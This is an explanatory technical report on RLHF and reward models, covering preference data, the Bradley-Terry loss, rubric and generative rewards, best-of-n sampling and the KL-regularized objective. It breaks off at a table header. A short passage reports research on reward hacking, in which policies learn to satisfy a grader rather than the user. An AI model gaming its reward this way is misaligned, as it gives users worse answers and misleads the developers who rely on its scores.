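# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Reward Models: Encoding Human Preferences for Language Models and Image-Text Data

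## Background: why language models are trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. In the usual process for language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then use its scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The modern form of RLHF grew out of experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

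### What a pretrained model does, and what fine-tuning adds

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives each possible next token a probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

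p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. In the process, the model learns grammar and many facts. To generate text, a program samples the next token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the passage, and repeats.

The objective of predicting the next word makes no reference to a user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) took this as the starting point for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for following instructions. OpenAI demonstrated the difference between the two models with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," an example reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University. GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity,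 relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could appear in a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon and sent back pictures.

A larger, later model behaves in much the same way. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped.

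The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good example answers and continue training the pretrained model to imitate those answers. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. InstructGPT's training set had about 13,000 prompts, with example answers written by hired labelers. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

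Training on demonstrations gives the model the question-and-answer format and much of the desired manner. But Liu and colleagues point out that good demonstrations are expensive, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. Lambert adds that the training works one token at a time and includes no negative examples, so the model is never shown an answer marked as worse. It also gets no credit for an answer that is as good as the demonstration but worded differently.

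### Policy and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model using only scores, without example answers. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the average reward.

Lambert illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random. Training then makes actions that lead to more reward more probable, so the policy learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without anyone listing the right action for each temperature.

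For a language model, the prompt x is the state and the complete answer y is the action. The model is the policy π(y | x), the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. In the standard setup, each episode has one step, in which the answer receives a single score r(x, y). The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average score over the prompts that matter.

The difficulty is in specifying the reward, r. A thermostat's reward fits on one line, but no one can write such a line for "helpful". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behavior that satisfies the function but isn't what the designer wanted. Existing formulas for scoring text have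 the same problem. Researchers grade translation systems with the BLEU score, which measures a translation's overlap with reference translations, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists BLEU among the measures that yield degenerate output when a system optimizes them directly.

### Why people compare answers

If no formula can specify the reward, a person could assign it by hand. But reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and the person would have to score all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected human judgments on less than 1% of their agent's interactions and trained a model to predict the reward for the rest.

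People can give feedback as demonstrations, numerical grades or comparisons. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Grading is less demanding, but Leike and colleagues observe that people generally do poorly when they train an agent by giving it scores directly. Comparisons are the least demanding. Christiano and colleagues found them easier to give than scores in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons also suit matters of taste. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most readers can choose one, even though few could say what a correct poem would be.

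Each such judgment produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the name it gave, its length or its caution.

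Training on human comparisons relies on the assumption that good answers are easier to recognize than to write. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and support it with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation. The analogy is suggestive at best, because a labeler may well misjudge a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject, whereas a procedure for checking round trips makes no mistakes. Leike and colleagues accept that people cannot evaluate some work without help, such as machine code or actions whose effects come late. For these cases they propose recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems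 trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

### Where the method comes from

The statistics are the oldest part, dating to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* set out how to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always choose the same one. Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the two lie on the observer's scale. The more often one specimen wins, the greater the distance. In the simplest case, if A wins 76 comparisons out of 100, the two specimens lie about one unit apart. The unit is the spread in how excellent a single specimen appears from one occasion to the next. Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct. He also warned that pooling many judges is safe only if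 the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens.

In 1952, Bradley and Terry published a closely related model, which uses the logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Zermelo had documented it in 1928, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win. In RLHF, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to compare answers instead of players.

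RLHF mainly took from inverse reinforcement learning its way of posing the problem, which is to learn a reward rather than write one. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the task of finding the reward function that a given optimal behavior optimizes. The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behavior, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the approach to tasks such as driving, where a good driver trades off several things but would struggle to write down the weights. Someone still has to demonstrate the task, and Lambert remarks that the technique itself is oddly absent from RLHF practice.

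Preference-based reinforcement learning used comparisons instead of demonstrations. In the early 2010s, Akrour, Wilson, Fürnkranz and their colleagues trained agents on preferences between segments of behavior. Akrour's group worked on small problems and assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. A related system, TAMER, learned a reward model from people's scores of single actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the preference-based approach to deep neural networks. They had contractors compare video clips one to two seconds long, and trained the reward model and the policy at the same time.

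Leike and colleagues turned this into a research program the following year. They split the problem of getting an agent to act as its user intends into two parts. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. This lets developers examine the objective separately from the behavior. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, set aside the question of whose preferences to learn, and acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

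Lambert doubts that these parts fit together well. The usual justification for reducing preferences to one number is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which holds for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms holds for the labels in RLHF, because preferences change over time, depend on framing and have many dimensions. The scores can still be useful for prediction, but there may be no single true score behind the labels.

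### The pipeline on one prompt

Ouyang and colleagues fixed the sequence of steps that later work treats as standard. With the moon-landing prompt it would run like this:

1. A labeler writes a good explanation for a six-year-old. Together with thousands of other demonstrations it serves for supervised fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model produces several new answers to the prompt, and a labeler ranks them. Suppose one answer tells of astronauts who flew in a rocket and walked on the moon, and another explains orbital insertion. The labeler puts the first above the second, which makes a preference pair.
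3. Developers train the reward model on such pairs until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher score. The InstructGPT comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.
4. The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, answers a further set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the fine-tuned model.

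Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process. In the InstructGPT work, most comparisons came from the fine-tuned models and some from later policies.

The preferences came from a specific group of people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, and its researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of that group, rather than to "human values" more broadly.

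### What now sits beside the human reward model

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) suggests that this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. That account fits light fine-tuning better than current practice. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, took about 5% as many processor hours as the pretraining of its base model, and Lambert expects the share to keep growing. Much of the new effort goes into rewards that do not come from human comparisons.

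The smallest change to RLHF is to have a language model label the comparisons instead of a person, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Liu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback and treat it as an extension of RLHF. Sometimes a short program can do the labeling. Lambert describes prompting a model twice for a description of the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. The lowercase answer becomes the chosen one, and code can check the label.

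Verifiable rewards need no preference score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual forms as an exact match with a known answer in mathematics or a unit test in programming. Such rewards work only where there is a ground truth to check. A program can count the sentences in an explanation of the moon landing, but it has no simple test for whether a six-year-old would understand the explanation.

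Written rubrics are meant to cover what remains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator, now often a language model, can apply one by one. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. For the moon landing, the questions might be whether the answer mentions that people walked on the moon and whether it avoids technical terms. A developer can then see which criterion an answer failed, which a single preference score does not show.

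Developers combine preference data with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs, then briefly on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1's main reinforcement learning run used reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, and its final stage combined these rewards with preference reward models for general requests. More recent recipes, such as Xiaomi's for MiMo-V2-Flash, train separate specialists with extensive reinforcement learning and then distill them into one model.

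Rubrics share a weakness with learned scores, since a policy can learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions against one grader and checked the answers with a panel of three strong models from other families. With a weak grader, large gains in the training score did not carry over to the panel. Stronger graders reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even with a strong grader, judges who did not use the rubric could rate the answers that grader favored as worse overall. Those answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

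## How a reward model is trained from preference labels

Training a reward model begins with choosing the answers people will compare. Developers usually draw them from the language model they are training or a closely related one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls such data on-policy, although in reinforcement learning the term more strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. Each family of models has its own patterns of wording and format, and a reward model is best prepared to score those patterns when it has been trained on comparisons of them.

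*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the chat models of that name, describes how the company collected preference labels. A labeler wrote a prompt and compared two answers to it. To make the answers differ, Meta sampled them from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Labels came in weekly batches. As the chat model improved, its answers changed, and a reward model trained on older answers could quickly lose accuracy on the new ones. Meta therefore gathered fresh comparisons with the latest model before each new round of training, and collected more than 1.4 million in total.

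### What labelers do

Many labeling interfaces record how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without ties, and notes that developers commonly reduce ratings on either scale to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. Meta used four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". For InstructGPT, labelers graded each answer from 1 to 7, marked problems such as made-up facts, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt.

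Written guidelines define which response counts as better. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. They reversed this priority for the final evaluations because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. An answer that complied with a harmful request could therefore win a comparison in training but lose the same comparison in evaluation. Under the evaluation guidelines, a helpful answer doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. For borderline cases, labelers were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

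Meta had labelers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and trained a reward model for each, because an answer such as instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but unsafe. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, so the chosen one was only the less bad of the two. In preference data generally, "chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

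### From language model to reward model

At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. Its output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers remove the output layer and put a much smaller one in its place, called a scalar head. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

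r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the hidden state for prompt x and answer y, and η is the list of weights. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, these lists contain 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

The head usually takes as input the hidden state at the last token, which is often a special end-of-text marker. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole answer.

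Training adjusts the entire network along with the head. If developers froze the network and fitted only the head's weights, η, the task would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' hidden states, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

Developers also have to choose which model to start from. Meta started from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Otherwise, Meta reasoned, the reward model might favor answers with invented facts. Ouyang and colleagues instead used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. Reward models of the largest size could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable and reinforcement learning with them required much more compute.

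### The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss

A label says which answer won, while the reward model produces a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It gives each answer a positive strength p and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A scalar head can output any number, including a negative one, so the strength is set to p = eʳ, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives

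P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. This is an assumption about how people choose, and it fails if, for example, their preferences run in a circle.

Training then looks for the parameters that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels would give a vanishingly small number, so developers add up their logarithms, and they put a minus sign in front to get a quantity to minimize. For one preference pair, the loss is

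L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, also gives a second form that appears in the literature, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is algebraically the same.

Suppose the reward model scores the two explanations of the moon landing from the previous section, giving the story about astronauts 2.0 and the account of orbital insertion 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeler prefers the story. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the labeler prefers the story, and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the labeler prefers the account of orbital insertion. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

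The gradient gives the direction and strength of the correction. Its size for each score is 1 minus the probability that the model had assigned to the actual label. When the label agrees with the prediction, training pushes the story's score up and the other score down, each with a force of 0.18. When the label disagrees, it pushes the story's score down and the other one up with a force of 0.82, more than four times as strong. (These are pushes on the scores. What changes is the network's parameters, which all answers share, so one update also moves the scores of other answers.)

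Suppose 100 labelers judge this pair and 82 choose the story. Their combined push toward a wider gap is 82 × 0.18, which equals the other 18 labelers' push toward a narrower one, 18 × 0.82, so the gap stays at 1.5. The loss thus converts the share of votes into a gap between scores, and it treats disagreement among labelers as noise around a single value. If all 100 chose the story, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

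### Why scores for different prompts have no common scale

Add 10 to both scores in the example. The story now has 12.0 and the other answer 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5 and the loss still 0.20. The same holds for any constant c that depends only on the prompt:

(r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c) = r_chosen − r_rejected

Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because each preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt and the constant cancels. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model gives a poem 3.0 and a proof 1.0 for two different prompts, its training data therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the poem is the better answer to its prompt. Because the network shares parameters across prompts, the constants tend not to vary wildly, but the labels don't determine them.

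Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that developers should either fix the constant by convention or use the scores only for comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of their reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. This sets the overall level of the scores, but it doesn't change the differences between prompts because the shift is the same for every prompt.

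Doubling both scores in the example, however, widens the gap to 3.0 and raises the predicted probability to 0.95, which labels from 100 people could easily contradict. Comparisons therefore determine the size of the gaps, as long as labelers sometimes disagree.

### Rankings, ties and margins

A labeler who has already read a prompt can rank several answers to it in little extra time, so Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between 4 and 9 answers at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training labels at the expense of new ones. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. With nine answers, for example, each answer appears in eight pairs. The researchers then processed all pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, so that the reward model reads each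 answer only once and a prompt with nine answers does not outweigh one with four.

The Plackett-Luce model treats the whole ranking as one observation. It imagines the labeler picking the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers ranked A, B, C, the probability is

P(A, B, C) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B + e^r_C) × e^r_B / (e^r_B + e^r_C)

If a third answer with a score of 0 is added to the two about the moon landing, the formula gives 0.74 × 0.62, or 0.46. For two answers, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The developers of Starling, an early family of open models trained with RLHF, used a loss of this type.

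Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties between responses, then dropped those ties from training. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an alternative from Nakano and colleagues, who counted a tie as half a win for each response. Under that rule, training on a tie would move the two scores in the example toward each other, because the loss is lowest when they are equal.

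Reducing every label to a winner and a loser discards what labelers said about strength. To use that information, Meta subtracted a margin m inside the loss for Llama 2:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The stronger the stated preference, the larger the margin. Lambert gives the example of answers graded 5 and 2, which have a margin of 3. If the reward model scored them 2.0 and 0.5, the loss would be 1.70, the same as if the scores were swapped and there were no margin, and training would push hard to widen the gap. Meta found that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly. However, with a margin, the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into the odds that one answer is preferred to the other.

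Margins also depend on the grading scale, which differs between datasets. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a project on large-scale AI feedback, trained its reward model on several datasets, and the mismatched scales could have made training unstable. It therefore scaled all margins to between 0 and 1 and used zero for datasets that had only rankings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin, which it had used a year earlier in Llama 2, because the benefit shrank as the data grew. For some prompts, Meta's labelers instead improved the chosen answer by hand, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected.

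No alternative to the ordinary loss has become standard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that every model with a modified loss scored lower on average than one with the ordinary loss. They caution that the result may not hold for other models.

Most developers train the reward model for one epoch, a single pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to half had little effect, but training for several epochs quickly made predictions on held-out comparisons worse. Meta also stopped after one epoch. Extra epochs probably hurt because most pairs have only one label, so the model can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores, even where a second labeler would have disagreed. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues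 ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 epochs, because human ratings kept improving after the loss on held-out data had started to rise.

### Outcome and process reward models

For mathematics and similar tasks, developers also train reward models on correctness labels instead of comparisons. Lambert traces this to Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 trained models to check solutions to grade-school math problems.

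An outcome reward model learns whether the final answer is right. Each solution has its own label z, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and needs no second solution to compare with. In the usual design, the model estimates at every token t the probability pₜ that the solution will turn out correct. The loss, averaged over tokens, is

−[z log pₜ + (1 − z) log(1 − pₜ)]

A process reward model learns to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Training it requires a label for each step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model makes its prediction at the end of each step.

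Outcome and process reward models can rate the same solution differently. Suppose a problem asks how many pens remain if someone has three boxes of four and gives two pens away. A solution gives 3 × 4 = 14 and then 14 − 2 = 10. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. An outcome reward model would learn to predict at each token that this solution is correct, while a process reward model would learn that both steps are wrong.

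Training on correctness also removes the free constant. Each label is absolute, so a predicted probability of 0.9 means the same thing for every problem. This depends on the labels, not the subject matter. If a developer pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, the result is a preference reward model, as Lambert notes, and the constant is free again.

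Meta used outcome and process reward models for Llama 3 to remove solutions with faulty intermediate steps from the training data. On harder problems, it also used the process scores to guide a search through possible next steps.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and writes its judgment as text. In the basic version, the prompt contains instructions for judging, the user's question and the two answers, labeled A and B. The model first compares the answers in a short explanation, then gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that instructs the model to ignore the order and length of the answers. This instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them, so careful users take further steps.

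Liu, Zeng and colleagues built a judge of this kind in 2025 to label training data. Their prompt contained the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight similar pairs that people had already labeled. They randomized the order of the two answers and sampled several verdicts from each language model in a group. They then took each model's most common verdict and combined these across models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias.

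Developers can also train the judge. J1, another system from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to encourage a language model to reason before it gives a verdict, and it can take a majority vote over 32 judgments. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are other generative reward models from that year. All of them use more compute per judgment than a scalar head, which processes the answer once and generates no text. They also give developers an explanation to inspect, though a plausible explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. A verdict on a pair must be converted to a number before most reinforcement learning algorithms can use it, so some judges grade each answer separately.

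### Rubric-based rewards

Some rubric systems write new criteria for each prompt. LMUnit, for example, derives requirements from the context and has language models check an answer against them like the unit tests that programmers run on code. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made one rubric for all prompts, starting from the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave:

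1. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, the source passage and guidance for the grader. After repeated checks for gaps, overlaps and vague rules, the rubric had 329 items. Excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback are separate items, so that a higher score always means more of one behavior.
2. A language model scored candidate answers on the items. An answer alone does not show whether agreement with the user is sycophancy. For such items the grader also saw new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scored whether the substance had changed.
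3. A language model ranked the same candidates under the guidance of the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weight for each item so that the weighted sum of the scores predicted the rankings. To save cost they used only 89 items, mostly those on which the candidates differed.
4. The weighted sum served as the reward. For each prompt in a separate set, the researchers selected the candidate with the highest reward and used it for supervised fine-tuning.

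Like a scalar head, the formula multiplies a list of numbers by a list of weights, but here each number has a name. When the fitted weights turned out to reward sycophancy, the researchers could see which weight was responsible and change it, which no one can do by looking at 4,096 unnamed numbers. When they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became both more helpful and more harmful.

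It is less clear how far the fitted weights can be trusted. The model under training did both the scoring and the ranking, so its blind spots could affect both. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, the rewards fitted with two of the three models agreed with established reward models about as often as the established models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the third model and on the other kinds of prompt.

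### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combined human and AI labels

Scalar reward models have improved too, mainly through better data. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of eight models from Skywork AI, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, a language model had written the prompt or the answers. In a test on an earlier version of the collection, 12 million extra pairs with their original labels did no better than the team's small initial set. The team therefore tried to extend a limited amount of careful human labeling to the whole collection.

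The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered up to about a million pairs. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge it. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs, and their labels are the "gold" data. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they could not let a model decide. Language models produced the "silver" labels, using the judging procedure described above.

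In each round, the team trained a reward model on silver labels, tested it on gold ones, and used the results to choose which pairs to label next. If the model gave a gold label a probability p of 0.5 or less, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabeled pool. If p was above 0.5, the number was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A correct prediction with a probability of 0.82, as in the moon-landing example, would bring in two more pairs, while a wrong prediction would bring in up to eight.

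The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. The team trained another reward model on gold labels alone and kept a pair if its original label agreed with this gold model and also with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges. This left 26 million pairs. Many of the discarded pairs became useful when the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and one of the eight models, an experimental release, was also trained on these swapped pairs.

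Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them the paper's authors, worked for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final set. At the stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have verified closer to 100,000 in that time.

These few labels made a large difference. In a controlled test of one round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. The annotators' tools mattered just as much. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who also had the descriptions, search and language models improved it by 3.2.

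If the models in the second stage share a mistake, they will accept labels that contain it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues checked a random sample of labels against human judgment. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

When filtering, annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. About three quarters of the pairs are objective by the project's own classification. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines for each pair may miss minority preferences. In their early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

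## How the reward changes the language model

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is to choose among the language model's answers without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers to a prompt from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which apply extra computation to a single query.

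### Choosing among samples

Suppose the reference model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. Best-of-16 returns C if at least one of the 16 samples is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. It returns A only if every sample is A, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. C goes from the least common answer to the most common, although the language model's parameters have not changed.

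KL divergence measures how far such a procedure moves the distribution of answers from the reference model's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π comes to favor answers that π_ref seldom gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, many papers give the divergence as

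log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as those papers assumed, the exact value. In the example with A, B and C, the true figure is 1.62. The gap can be much larger. If there are only two answers, equally likely and one better than the other, selection can at most double the better answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, meanwhile, keeps growing with n. It is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples, which is normal for a long explanation but not for a yes-or-no question.

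Even the upper bound grows slowly. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than sixty times the computation but raises the bound only from 1.84 to 5.91 nats. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh sample from the reference model, under the same reward model, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 94% for n = 16, because the fresh sample has at least a one-in-17 chance of being the best of all 17. People might judge the two answers differently than the reward model does.

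Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit to show that a faulty reward model's error rate on selected answers is at most n times its error rate on ordinary samples.

Sampling 16 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so developers often do the sampling once, during training. They generate several answers to each of many prompts, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the language model on them with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. This is called rejection sampling, after a technique in statistics. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, usually at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. DeepSeek used the method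 for R1, sampling from a late checkpoint of its main reinforcement learning run to build a set of about 800,000 training examples.

Developers can keep the best answer to each prompt for fine-tuning, or the best answers overall. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers each, taking the five highest scores overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. This is risky with a preference reward model because its scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the fifth prompt may be left out only because its scores happen to be low. Lambert also suggests fine-tuning a second model on answers picked at random from the same pool, as a control. If the model trained on high-scoring answers does no better, selecting answers by reward didn't help on those prompts.

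### The objective and its optimum

Fine-tuning on the winners treats a narrow victory the same as a wide one. Reinforcement learning makes use of the size of the scores. Its standard objective in RLHF is to find the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) over answers from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

averaged over the prompts. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.5, each further nat has to bring at least 0.5 more reward to be worth it.

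Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, here C. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that if the scores aren't exactly right, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Later experiments in this report measure how this happens as KL divergence grows. The penalty is also meant to preserve what the reference model can already do.

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, inserting the definition of KL divergence and taking out the factor −β gives

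objective = −β × average of [ log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r/β = log (π*/π_ref) + log Z. When this replaces r/β in the objective, the reference model drops out:

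objective = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For A, B and C with β = 1, the three products are 0.6, 0.82 and 2.01, which add up to 3.42. Dividing by that total gives the probabilities in the third row of this table:

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL divergence |
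|---|---|---|---|---|---|
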